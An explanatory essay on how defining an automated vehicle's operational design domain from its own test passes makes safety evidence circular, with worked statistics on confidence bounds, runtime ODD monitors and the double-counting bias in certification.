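# Circularity When a Driving System's Own Test Results Define Its Approved Operating Domain

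## Operating domains and how test results come to define them

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. Developers design each system for a limited range of roads, places, speeds, weather, light and traffic, which engineers and regulators call its operational design domain (ODD). One taxi service may cover a few well-mapped districts at low speed, while a motorway feature may work only on divided roads in dry weather. Authorities approve an automated vehicle only for the conditions in its ODD, so the ODD also limits what the developer has to prove.

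Engineers specify an operating domain as a list of conditions with permitted values. *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, an explainer from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the three headings of the British specification PAS 1883: environmental conditions (weather, illumination, connectivity), scenery (zones, junctions, the drivable area) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). On the road, the system has to keep comparing its surroundings with the list. If conditions move outside the domain, the driver can take over at Level 3, but a Level 4 system cannot rely on a driver and has to slow down, find a safe spot and stop.

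Deciding how many conditions to list takes judgement. In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for the car industry, Hawkins reviews several published catalogues of conditions, one detailed enough to grade cloud cover, and concludes that their compilers would not claim they are complete. He warns that if engineers omit an important condition, they may also leave it out of the safety work, and it can become a hazard nobody anticipated. But listing everything would make the description too large to handle.

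A declared domain is one that a team writes down from design intent before it runs the tests that certify the vehicle. An inferred domain is drawn from data, for instance around the conditions in which tests passed or recorded driving is plentiful. Circularity arises with inferred domains because a developer can use the same passes twice, once to draw the boundary and once to certify the vehicle inside it.

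In practice the two kinds mix. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how aviation engineers usually fix operating conditions early, as requirements, and then allot portions of them to subsystems. Its example is a machine-learning component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the designers overlooked them, experience in service would lead them to raise the limit, perhaps to 0.5, making the "as-operated" domain wider than the "as-specified" one. The engineers also find too few take-off records from below sea level to apply machine learning there, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. Data therefore change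 the declared limits in both directions, but neither change depends on how well the model performs. The engineers would have excluded the low altitudes even if the model had handled its few records from them perfectly.

### An intention or a performance

SAE International's standard J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". The full definition, quoted by Fraunhofer IKS, also mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Because the definition depends on what the system was designed for, anyone can determine whether heavy rain belongs to the domain by reading the design documents, without any test driving. If a car designed for rain leaves the road in rain, the car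 has a defect, but rain is still part of its domain.

Researchers who build safety monitors for machine learning use the term differently. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the ODD as the set of conditions under which using the learned components "does not endanger the safety of the system". This definition depends on how the system performs, which makes failure inside the domain impossible by definition. If the car leaves the road in heavy rain, then heavy rain was never in the domain, whatever the designers intended.

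There is a decent reason to want a definition of this second sort. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, observe that engineers usually understand what an autonomous system must do, and can state it formally, but do not fully know the environmental conditions under which the system will do it. They give the example of a module that tracks speed signs. Its developers train it on a set of labelled images, but whether it works may also depend on the weather or the car's speed. Neither analysis on the image set alone nor the designers' intentions can show how these conditions affect the module, so somebody has to test it in a real or simulated car.

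*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, restates the formal version of the performance definition from Torfah's group. The definition uses the quantities that can be observed at runtime, a mapping from everything that happens in the system to those observations, and a prediction horizon of d time steps. A sequence of observations lies in the domain only if every system history that would produce it keeps satisfying the safety specification for another d steps, however the run continues. This is strict because if two situations look identical to the sensors and one of them ends in a collision, both are excluded from the domain.

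A perfect classifier is also impossible to build for a real vehicle because, as Cluitmans points out, it would need data from every possible run. Any performance-based domain that a developer writes down is therefore an estimate from a finite number of tests, so it matters how much those tests can establish.

### What a clean test record proves

In a test run, the system drives through one situation on a road, on a track or in a simulator, and passes if it meets a criterion such as avoiding a collision. To count runs, engineers sort them by conditions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) describe driving at night in rainy weather, for example, as driving between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. Combining these conditions with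 a manoeuvre, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic with no signal to stop that traffic, gives a cell, which is one combination of conditions in which runs are counted.

The failure rate of a cell is the share of runs the system would fail if testing continued forever, so it can only be estimated. If a team sees no failures in 30 runs, the naive estimate is zero, which is implausibly low. A better figure is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

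For a clean record the bound is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now raise p until that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 clean runs, the bound is about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). With 300 it is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

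The 95% means that if the true failure rate were any higher than the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. For example, a system that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure.

The rule holds only under three conditions. The runs must be independent, so 300 near-copies of one simulated left turn do not count as 300 runs. The software must stay the same throughout. Finally, the cell must not have been chosen because its runs were clean, and defining a domain from test results may violate this condition.

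The number of cells also grows quickly as conditions are added. Three kinds of weather, two light conditions, five manoeuvres and four speed bands make 120 cells, and 300 clean runs in each would take 36,000 runs. A developer with 3,600 runs has 30 per cell, which, if all are clean, give a bound of 10% in each. Pooling the 3,600 clean runs gives a bound of 0.083%, but this applies to the average failure rate across all the cells, weighted by how often the team tested each one. One cell with a failure rate of 9% would add only 0.075 percentage points to that average, and would produce 30 clean runs about 6% of the time.

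### Excluding conditions after failures

The most obvious way to derive an operating domain from test results is to exclude the conditions in which the system tested badly. Fraunhofer IKS describes a cautious version, in which engineers limit the system to a small set of operating conditions they have tested and found safe, then add conditions as the system matures and passes new tests. A low-speed autonomous taxi might begin in one thoroughly tested area, with fixed routes and hours.

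Hawkins instead begins with a domain and narrows it. The initial limits come from what the vehicle can perceive, as when bright sunlight at a low angle blinds the cameras, and from what it can physically do, as when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance. The developer then has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show enough safety within the conditions, Hawkins says, further restrictions may be necessary. He recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail in later rounds wherever experience shows that the vehicle is sensitive.

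A development cycle that combines the two might go as follows. A team tests the vehicle 30 times in each of its domain's 120 cells, and the vehicle fails at least once in 14 of them. The team removes those 14 cells from the domain, repairs the software, and repeats the tests in them. It then restores the nine cells where the vehicle now passes. The domain now has 115 cells, and the vehicle had no failures in the latest tests in any of them.

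Excluding conditions where the system failed its tests is reasonable engineering, since the alternative is to send cars into conditions where they are known to fail. But some exclusions are better founded than others. A team that excludes low sun because it knows what glare does to a camera is relying on a mechanism that will still hold tomorrow, so the exclusion can sensibly cover sun angles that nobody has tested. If a team instead excludes left turns in rain at dusk because two runs out of 30 went wrong for reasons it never found, its only evidence is those two runs. The real cause may also be present in neighbouring cells, where it has not yet produced a failure.

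Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside a domain according to its listed parameters but that engineers would have placed outside it if they had described it with one more parameter. For example, if a failure in full sunshine turns out to have happened at a sun angle below ten degrees, the team can add sun angle to the list and move the failure outside the domain. Sometimes the first description really was too crude. But with enough parameters, some combination will always single out the failed runs, whether or not it has anything to do with why they failed. Hawkins's second requirement partly guards against this, because an exclusion is useful only if the vehicle can recognise the excluded condition on the road, not just if engineers can identify it afterwards from the test log.

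In this procedure the test runs are the boundary data, because they set the boundary. It is less clear which results are the certifying data, meaning those the developer offers as evidence of safety inside the boundary. Fraunhofer IKS mentions trials within the finished domain but does not say whether these must be separate from the tests that selected the conditions. Hawkins asks for a demonstration of safety within the defined conditions and allows the conditions to shrink until the demonstration succeeds. He does not say whether the demonstration must start afresh after each cut. A developer following either text could submit the clean records of the surviving 115 cells and believe it had done what was asked.

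### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

In the second procedure, an algorithm does the sorting. Torfah and colleagues built it into VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, and illustrate it with TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line of the runway. They received the network as a black box, with no information about its training images.

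The engineers first write a short program that describes the situations to simulate and how often each should occur. In the TaxiNet example, the time of day ranges from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centre line and up to 30 degrees off its heading. VerifAI draws situations from this description and runs each one in a flight simulator. It can spread its draws evenly or use earlier results to favour situations likely to end in failure. It checks every run against a specification, for instance that the aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres off the line for more than ten time steps.

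The engineers then use the simulated runs to train the monitor. They first discard any data the aircraft could not reliably observe in service. They keep weather and time of day, but the camera image is better left out because the reliability of the camera-based network is in question. They cut each run into short segments and label each segment by what happened a few steps after it ended, so that the monitor can warn before a violation. The number of steps depends on how long a safe response takes. A learning algorithm then fits a classifier to the labelled segments, and this classifier serves as the monitor. The boundary it learns between segments followed by safe outcomes and those followed by violations is an inferred domain.

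Some segments have the same observations but opposite labels, because one run was safe and the other was not. Torfah and colleagues deal with these conflicts in a separate step before the learning starts. Under the strict definition, the conflicts would need no resolving, since one bad outcome puts the observation outside the domain. The classifier's boundary can therefore be looser than the definition it is supposed to approximate.

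A first monitor will make mistakes, so the next step is to search for them and use them to improve it. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* calls this counterexample-guided refinement. Cluitmans tried a variant on a driving problem in which a simulated car has to avoid hitting a parked one. He counted both missed alarms, where the monitor raises no alarm and a violation follows, and false alarms as counterexamples. He trained decision trees, a simple and readable kind of classifier, over several rounds in three scenarios of growing complexity. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked. He scored the result mainly by the violation rate, the share of runs that broke the safety specification, and the alarm rate, the share in which the monitor intervened.

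In the simple scenario this worked, with very few violations and a stable alarm rate. As the scenarios grew more complex, the monitors overfitted and became oversensitive, and the alarm rate climbed far above the violation rate. Cluitmans measured the alarm rate as well as violations because, judged by violations alone, the best possible monitor is one that always raises the alarm and so never lets the system drive. Similarly, an empty operating domain has no failures inside it, and a very small one has almost none. Any score that rewards the absence of failures inside the domain will therefore also reward shrinking it.

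Here the labelled segments and any counterexamples the engineers add in later rounds set the boundary. The evidence is how the system performs in simulation with the monitor switched on. This is better than counting the old passes again, because the runs are new. But they come from the same scenario description as the training runs, and once the engineers add a batch of mistakes to the training data, that batch also helps set the boundary. Someone also chose what the scenario description covers. As written, the TaxiNet program never generates night scenes, and any rain it generates has an intensity of at least 25%, so a monitor trained on its output has no examples of night or lighter rain.

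### Drawing the boundary around recorded data

Christensen and colleagues derive the domain with little or no use of failures. They argue that experts can often state the range of each parameter but find it almost impossible to define in advance how parameters constrain one another, particularly when something as complicated as weather is involved. They want to recover the domain afterwards from records, for example for older systems that never had a full description. They first define the domain by intention, as the conditions under which a system "is intended to function safely", but then compute it from where the data lie.

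Each record is a point in a space with one axis per parameter. The engineers first separate the records that belong to the domain from any that explicitly do not, and they set aside a portion of the first group as held-out data. Among the rest they merge near-duplicates, so that an hour of steady cruising does not pass for thousands of distinct conditions. Every record that survives is an anchor point, x_i, and around it the method places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

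α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

The matrix Σ_i sets how wide the bell is along each axis. It depends on the neighbours. Where anchors lie close together the bells are wide enough to bridge the gaps between them, and an isolated anchor gets a narrow one, so that one odd record cannot claim much territory. The bells then combine into a single number, the affinity of a condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) · (1 − α_2(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

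If two anchors each contribute 0.5, the affinity is 0.75, and a third such anchor raises it to 0.875. A condition counts as inside the domain when its affinity reaches a threshold.

The engineers use the held-out records to set the threshold. They decide what share of in-domain records they can accept wrongly excluding, perhaps 10%, and compute the affinity of every held-out record. With 999 held-out records and a 10% limit, they set the threshold at the 100th lowest value. As long as future in-domain records come from the same statistical source as the held-out ones, no more than 10% of them will fall outside. This guarantee limits how often the boundary wrongly excludes a condition, but not how often it wrongly admits one, which a safety authority has more reason to fear.

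The method has a separate step to avoid wrongly admitting conditions to the domain. If engineers have marked some records as outside the domain, the algorithm finds the marked record with the highest affinity, shrinks the bell that contributes most to it, and repeats until every marked record's affinity is below a chosen cap. Christensen and colleagues state that this works only at the locations of the marked records. A dangerous region that nobody has marked may remain in the domain.

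They tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component. From these they defined an excluded region, in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then measured what share of held-out points from that region each kind of boundary wrongly admitted. A convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around all the records, admitted 54.7% because it covers any hole in the data. The kernel method admitted 4.2%, which dropped to 0.55% when the researchers marked the region's recorded points as outside.

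Those results are good, but the problem was one of geometry, because the researchers defined the excluded region themselves by a rule about distance and time. The experiment shows that the method leaves a hole where it has no anchors, and a cleaner hole when it has marked points, but not that it can discover that close encounters are dangerous.

A domain kept close to the recorded data can omit much of the true domain. The collision-avoidance system has a known domain to compare against, and more than 99% of the validation points that the method admitted belonged to it. But with the threshold at the 10% setting, the method recovered only 59% of the validation points inside the known domain for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded states don't cover large parts of it. The task gets harder with more parameters. In a synthetic test with five parameters,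 a fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points outside the domain. Thresholds set on held-out records excluded at least 93.6% of such points across three synthetic domains, including the five-parameter one. A road domain based on PAS 1883 would have many more than five parameters.

Christensen and colleagues state the main limitation themselves, which is that the domain shows where operational data are dense, not where driving is safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out safe ones that never came up. A junction where a fleet has had a near miss every week for a year would be well inside such a domain, while an empty country road that no test car ever took would be outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues similarly that a runtime monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions, and that detecting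 inputs unlike the training data is the wrong goal.

The second limitation is that Christensen and colleagues drew their validation samples from the same processes that generated the anchor data. They did not examine what happens when operating conditions differ from those in development, or when some records are mislabeled. The good agreement was therefore found only on data like the anchor data.

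The boundary data are the recorded states, the held-out records that fix the threshold, and any points marked as outside. The researchers' evidence is that the resulting shape matches a known domain. Neither the data nor the match shows whether an aircraft or a car is safe within that shape. The researchers call the domain "one reproducible evidence artifact within a broader safety case" and leave the system's safety to separate work under other standards.

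The method accepts whatever labels the engineers supply, so a less careful developer could easily label passed test runs as inside the domain and failed runs as outside it. The algorithm would then return a domain defined by test passes, with a smooth boundary and a stated error rate. An assessor who receives only the finished boundary cannot tell which labels were used.

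## When defining the domain by test results is circular

Suppose the assessor does find out, and learns that the developer labelled passed runs as inside the domain and failed runs as outside it. She can then object that the evidence of safety is circular. In full, her objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the vehicle passed its tests.
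2. To show that the vehicle is safe in the domain, the developer presents tests in those conditions.
3. These are the same tests.
4. Therefore the tests could not have shown that the vehicle is unsafe in the domain.

If we ignore its repairs for now, the team whose vehicle failed in 14 of 120 cells simply removed those 14 and kept the 106 with clean records. If the vehicle had failed in 60 cells, the team would have kept the other 60, also with clean records. If it had failed in 119, the domain would have been one cell with a clean record. As long as one cell passes, the developer can truthfully report no failures inside the domain. Failures only shrink the domain, and the assessor can't tell by how much unless she knows how many cells the team started with.

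### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1 is false of the domain as most engineers define it. SAE's definition depends on design, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the ODD as fixing the boundaries within which the system "is required to work properly". On that definition, a team cannot remove a requirement by failing to meet it. The paper also says that test cases should cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. The usual order of work also counts against the premise. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, lists defining the ODD as the first step in traditional safety engineering. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, treat deciding what to validate as a first step towards validating the vehicle.

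Developers do not always work in that order. In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, the sociologists Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) drew on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others in the field between 2019 and 2021. They concluded that many developers do not design to tight specifications but explore what their technology can do by "testing its edges". Such developers may then define an ODD because other people expect them to have one. Interviews cannot show how common this is, and the industry has changed since 2021. But the objection needs only a weaker version of premise 1, that the approved domain is whatever part of the declared domain is left after testing. A team gets this result when it follows Hawkins's advice to add restrictions until it can demonstrate safety. Every remaining cell then has a clean record because the team removed the others.

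Premise 2 is too strong for most developers, who offer more than test results. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The evidence can include calculations of stopping distance or an analysis of what happens when a sensor breaks, and this evidence is not circular even if the team also used its test results to draw the boundary. Koopman adds that somebody or something has to handle departures from the environment. Passing tests inside the domain cannot show that the vehicle will notice when it is leaving. The objection therefore applies only to the part of a safety case that depends on clean test records. That part may be large for a driving system built on neural networks, because engineers cannot determine a network's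 limits from its design as they can with a brake.

Whether the objection succeeds depends most on premise 3. If the team fixes the boundary and then runs new tests inside it, premise 3 is false and the objection fails. If the team submits the old logs, premise 3 is true. The case is harder to judge when the team repeats the same scenarios. In a simulator that behaves identically every time, an unchanged vehicle will pass every scenario it passed before, so the new logs will differ from the old ones only in their dates.

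Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his co-authors Kane and Black describe a related problem with software repairs in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019). They warn against running a simulation, fixing the bugs it reveals and rerunning it until the vehicle passes. The vehicle is then free only of the bugs that this set of tests can find, and subtly different bugs may remain. They call this the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing, and say that engineers need additional simulation input to validate a repair. Removing a cell from the domain has the same effect on the test record as repairing a bug, because the failures that the tests found disappear from it. The team in the 120-cell example did both. It readmitted nine cells because the repaired vehicle passed there, so those passes both set the boundary and served as evidence.

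The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "the domain" means whichever cells end up with clean records, no test could have found a failure in it. If it means a particular list of conditions that includes, say, unprotected left turns at night in rain, the tests could have found failures there. A vehicle that fails 10% of the time in that cell has a 4% chance of completing 30 clean runs, while one that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance. A clean record therefore favours the lower rate by about 17 to 1, and it remains evidence even though the team also used it to choose the cell.

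The mistake is to count this evidence twice. An assessor who knows the team's rule already knows that the vehicle passed in every cell on the list, so she learns nothing more from the logs. With a declared domain, a cell is on the list because the designers meant the vehicle to handle it, so she does learn something new from its log.

This objection is mostly implicit in writing on automated driving. Koopman and his co-authors apply their warning to software repairs, not to the boundary of the domain. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) lists phased deployment among the "bootstrapping" schemes that developers turn to because testing alone costs too much. It concludes that such schemes will not work as hoped, but it is criticizing the attempt to build up confidence from miles driven. In *Trials and tribulations*, Stilgoe asks what is on trial when cities host self-driving cars, and finds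 the trials a poor indication of possible urban futures. Tennant and Stilgoe come closest when they remark on developers who test first and define the ODD afterwards, though their concern is transparency, not statistics. One developer told them that his company had defined its ODDs very well but that the details were "a bit proprietary". If the details are secret, an outsider cannot find out whether premise 3 is true.

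### A definition, a double count and a precaution

People discussing operating domains easily confuse three things: defining the domain so that the vehicle is safe inside it by definition, counting the same test results twice, and driving only where the vehicle has done well in tests, as a precaution. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain*, Shakeri (2024) blames ambiguous terms in earlier definitions for many misconceptions about the operational design domain (ODD), and those terms are partly responsible for this confusion too.

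If a domain is defined as the conditions in which a vehicle drives safely, the claim that the vehicle is safe inside its domain is true by definition and needs no evidence. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that develops standards for testing and simulating vehicles, comes close to this when it describes an ODD as the operating environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely". Taken literally, that definition means tests can only help decide whether a particular street belongs to the domain.

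ASAM probably does not intend the literal reading. Its examples are ordinary lists of conditions, such as a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather for a motorway chauffeur system. It also tells engineers to define the domain first to establish what the vehicle can do, but under the literal definition they would have to know what the vehicle can do before defining the domain.

A developer can count its test results twice even with a sound definition. If it adopts SAE's wording and lists 115 cells by name, the claim that the vehicle is safe in all of them is not true by definition and may be false. But if the only evidence for that claim is the passes that put the cells on the list, rewording the definition won't help and the developer needs further evidence.

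Keeping the vehicle out of conditions where it has failed or has not been tested is a decision about where to drive, and it needs much less support than a claim that the vehicle is safe. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* describes using the ODD to restrict where the system is valid, which also limits how much the safety case and verification have to cover. This method depends on ensuring that the vehicle will not leave its ODD, and the paper offers four generic strategies for doing so. Two unexplained failures in 30 runs are a good reason to stay out of a cell, because a mistake would lose the company only some journeys. Thirty runs without a failure are a much weaker reason to drive in a cell, because a mistake could injure someone.

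A crash would distinguish the three cases. Suppose the vehicle hits a cyclist in a cell on its approved list. A developer relying on the literal definition can reply that the cell was evidently never in the domain, so the vehicle is still "safe inside its domain". A developer that counted its passes twice has made a false claim that its own tests could not have exposed. A developer that excluded cells only as a precaution said it had tested there without a failure. That is still true, and it can now exclude this cell too.

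An applicant for approval can turn the precaution into the double count within a single sentence. Writing "We operate only where testing has shown the vehicle to be safe" instead of "We operate only where we have tested without a failure" describes the same policy but adds a claim about evidence, which the runs used to set that policy may not be able to support.

### Circular analysis, and a defence of using data twice

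Neuroscientists call this double count circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) defines it as any analysis that "retrospectively selects features of the data" to characterise the variables under study, and thereby distorts the statistical test that follows.

In one example, researchers study how neurons respond to a manipulation and find no change across the whole population. They then divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone can produce this result. Some neurons were quiet at the first measurement by chance, and at the second they tend to be closer to their usual level. The same can happen to cells in an operating domain. Some cells have clean records by luck, and some of these will probably have failures in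 the next round of tests.

Makin and Orban de Xivry accept selection as long as the criterion is statistically independent of the results when the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is meant to challenge, is true. In a safety test, the null hypothesis is that the vehicle fails too often. The engineers who dropped altitudes below sea level from their take-off model because they lacked records met this condition. A boundary drawn around dense data, as Christensen and colleagues draw theirs, can also meet it, as long as the labels are not passes and failures. A team that keeps only the cells with no failures cannot meet it, because its criterion is the result itself.

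They advise reviewers to watch for implausibly large effects and to ask researchers why the selection criterion should be independent of the result. An assessor could do the same with the domain of 115 cells, which had no failures in 3,450 runs. She should ask how many failed runs lie outside it. If 14 of the original 120 cells produced failures in the first round, some of the others probably have the same weaknesses but did not fail in their 30 runs.

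Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, thinks critics make this kind of charge too readily. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) is about Type I errors, in which a researcher rejects a true null hypothesis. In vehicle approval, the equivalent would be accepting a cell as safe when the vehicle fails there too often. Rubin argues that researchers may use a result to form a hypothesis and then test it on the same data, as long as the second result is independent of the first. In his view, the reasoning becomes circular only when one result both supports the rationale for a hypothesis and counts as additional support for the hypothesis.

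This allows some reuse of data that a stricter rule would forbid. Suppose a team finds collisions in its logs at high speed, limits the domain to 50 km/h, and then uses the same logs to check how often the vehicle misread traffic lights below that speed. If the collisions have no bearing on how well the vehicle reads lights at low speed, the reuse does no harm. But the 115-cell application still fails Rubin's criterion if its only evidence is the clean records, because each cell's clean record is used both to include the cell in the domain and to show that the vehicle is safe there.

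Another of Rubin's arguments is more useful to the developer. Suppose researchers test in several European countries whether men and women differ in how much they like ice cream, but report only the result for France. Rubin says that this may bias claims about Europe but not claims about France. The French result might still be an error, but the error rate chosen for the French test already allows for that. A developer could likewise say that it makes no claim about the five excluded cells and that each remaining cell had its own fair test.

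I think Rubin's argument is sound for a single cell named in advance, but it works less well for an approval. The error rate in Rubin's account refers to an imaginary long series of repeated samples, whereas the vehicle will drive in all 115 cells, which the team admitted by the same rule. The team may have admitted some of them by luck, and nobody knows which ones.

Rubin describes rolling a 20-sided die until an eight comes up. He correctly says that the chance of an eight on the last roll was 5%, but the chance of at least one eight in 20 rolls is 64%. Similarly, a team that repairs and retests a cell until the vehicle passes gets repeated chances to pass by luck, at least when its repairs do not work. The authority needs to know how often this procedure lets in a bad cell, which the odds on the final attempt do not show.

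Rubin classes circularity as a theoretical error, which can invalidate a conclusion but does not raise the statistical error rate. Makin and Orban de Xivry hold that it distorts the statistics. On either account, the developer may not present the choice of a cell and its clean record as two separate pieces of support. The accounts differ on whether the failure rate calculated from the chosen cells is also wrong, which one can work out by arithmetic for a driving domain.

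### Hard cases

The standard illustration of circular evidence is the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. He could not have missed, because he had no target when he fired. If all 30 shots lie within a hand's breadth of one another, they still show that he can evidently hold a rifle steady. But if they are scattered across the barn and he paints the target around the tightest group of six, he has shown nothing, and the group looks impressive only if he hides the other 24 holes. Likewise, a developer that publishes the test cells its vehicle failed along with those it passed deceives people much less than one that submits only the finished domain. In either case, the marksman can show whether he is able to hit the painted target by firing at it again.

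A pressure vessel's rating also comes from test results, but it is not circular. Suppose a manufacturer pumps up five samples until they burst, at pressures between 40 and 46 bar, and rates the product at 10 bar. The failures all lie outside the approved range, but the manufacturer bases the rating on them and reports the pressures at which they happened. A vessel that withstands 40 bar will also withstand 10, so each burst test covers every lower pressure. The manufacturer also has only one number to set, so it cannot exclude small parts of the range wherever a sample did badly.

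The large margin also matters. If the manufacturer had set the rating at 39.9 bar, just under the weakest of its five samples, the charge of circularity would apply again, because the sixth vessel might burst at 38. Some driving limits are similar, since a car that can stop in time at 60 km/h can normally stop in time at 40. But most driving conditions can't be ranked from easier to harder in this way. A vehicle that copes with a busy junction might still fail at a quiet one, and a slower car is not always safer when it has to join fast traffic.

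Engineers can have a reason to exclude fog that doesn't come from the driving tests. Suppose laboratory measurements show that the camera cannot distinguish a pedestrian from the background beyond 10 metres in fog of a certain density. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. The engineers can therefore exclude driving at that speed in such fog before the vehicle's first test run.

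If the team has tested in fog, its records also show whether it excluded fog for a physical reason. Suppose the vehicle failed in five of eight fog cells and passed in the other three, perhaps because no pedestrian happened to be far enough ahead to matter. A team that goes by results will remove only the five failed cells, whereas a team that goes by the camera's limits will remove all eight, including the three the vehicle passed. Because the second team excludes fog regardless of the results there, it has not chosen the remaining clear-weather cells for their good results, so their records, including any failures, keep their full value as evidence.

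An independent reason for excluding a condition weakens the charge of circularity but does not remove it. The reason explains why fog is outside the domain, but it does not show that the vehicle is safe in clear weather. Engineers can also invent a plausible explanation for almost any failure afterward. Signs of a real explanation are that the team applies it to passes as well as failures, and that it correctly predicts failures in untested conditions.

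There is no such reason for excluding the junction. The vehicle fails one run there, the engineers cannot find out why, and they remove that junction from the map. This is a sensible precaution, but using the resulting record as evidence is the purest form of the double count, because the vehicle has not changed and its record inside the domain no longer contains a failure. If the engineers later discover that a parked lorry hid the oncoming traffic, they will have a cause that is not specific to this junction, and they can then exclude turns with a blocked view wherever these occur.

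### Letting the model reveal its own domain

These cases seem to favor defining the domain in advance, independently of the test results, but Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give the best argument against relying on that approach. People describe domains in human categories, such as road layouts, signs and weather, and then use the description to decide what data to collect and what to test. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, and its difficulties may not match those categories. In one of the paper's examples, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus, an error that people would be unlikely to anticipate from a list of weather, light and road types.

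They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a developmental automated vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system had repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path. In their view, engineers would not close this sort of gap by making the written domain stricter, testing more edge cases or training on more data. These efforts would fix a few more failures at best, and at worst would make everyone feel safer than they are.

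A physical reason for excluding a condition does not always justify the boundary. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, will be equally hard for the model. The fog exclusion avoids this mistake because it is based on measurements of the camera. If the team had excluded fog simply because human drivers find it hard, the boundary would not be circular, but it might still be in the wrong place.

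Their alternative starts from the human description. The engineers use it to design the system, then examine the trained model to find its actual operating domain, including gaps that the human description does not show. From this they write a refined description for further safety analysis. If they find a gap, they first look for a way to manage it elsewhere in the system, and retrain the model only if the risk is severe and they have no more effective remedy. Once the vehicle is in service, they monitor for departures from the actual domain and keep looking for gaps.

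This procedure is not circular in itself. The engineers look for failures rather than passes, and they use what they find to improve the system and its monitors. The procedure would become circular only if they then offered these results as proof that the vehicle is safe inside the refined domain. Ryan and McDermid do not say which tests should supply that proof. In the terms used here, their procedure produces boundary data, and the developer would still need certifying data from somewhere else.

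They are unsure how feasible the approach is, and they see a substantial challenge in translating a model's internal representation into conditions on the road that a safety engineer can use. The boundary also applies to only one version of the model. Developers often retrain their networks, and Ryan and McDermid note that if an update substantially changes the actual domain, the safety measures must change too. Any tests that certified the old domain would then need repeating.

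## How choosing the boundary after the tests biases the failure rate

The failure rate calculated from the chosen cells is also wrong, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose a developer divides its intended domain into 100 cells and runs 50 tests in each. The vehicle's true failure rate is 2% in every cell, but the developer does not know this. It approves every cell in which it saw no failures and excludes the rest.

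The probability that a cell has no failures in 50 runs is 0.98^50, or 0.364. On average, about 36 of the 100 cells pass, which gives the approved domain a record of about 36 × 50 = 1,800 failure-free runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3/1,800, or 0.17%. The true rate is 2%, twelve times that bound.

The finished domain shows 36 cells with no failures in 1,800 tests, but it doesn't show that the developer tested 100 cells and kept only those 36. If all the cells share one failure rate p, the chance that a cell passes all 50 of its tests is (1 − p)^50. Setting this to about 0.36 gives p ≈ 2%, so the developer should expect 36 failures in another 1,800 tests of the same cells. If the developer had chosen those cells before testing, the chance of 1,800 clean runs at a 2% failure rate would have been about one in six quadrillion, which is why the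 record looks impressive. That probability doesn't apply because the developer chose the cells after seeing the results.

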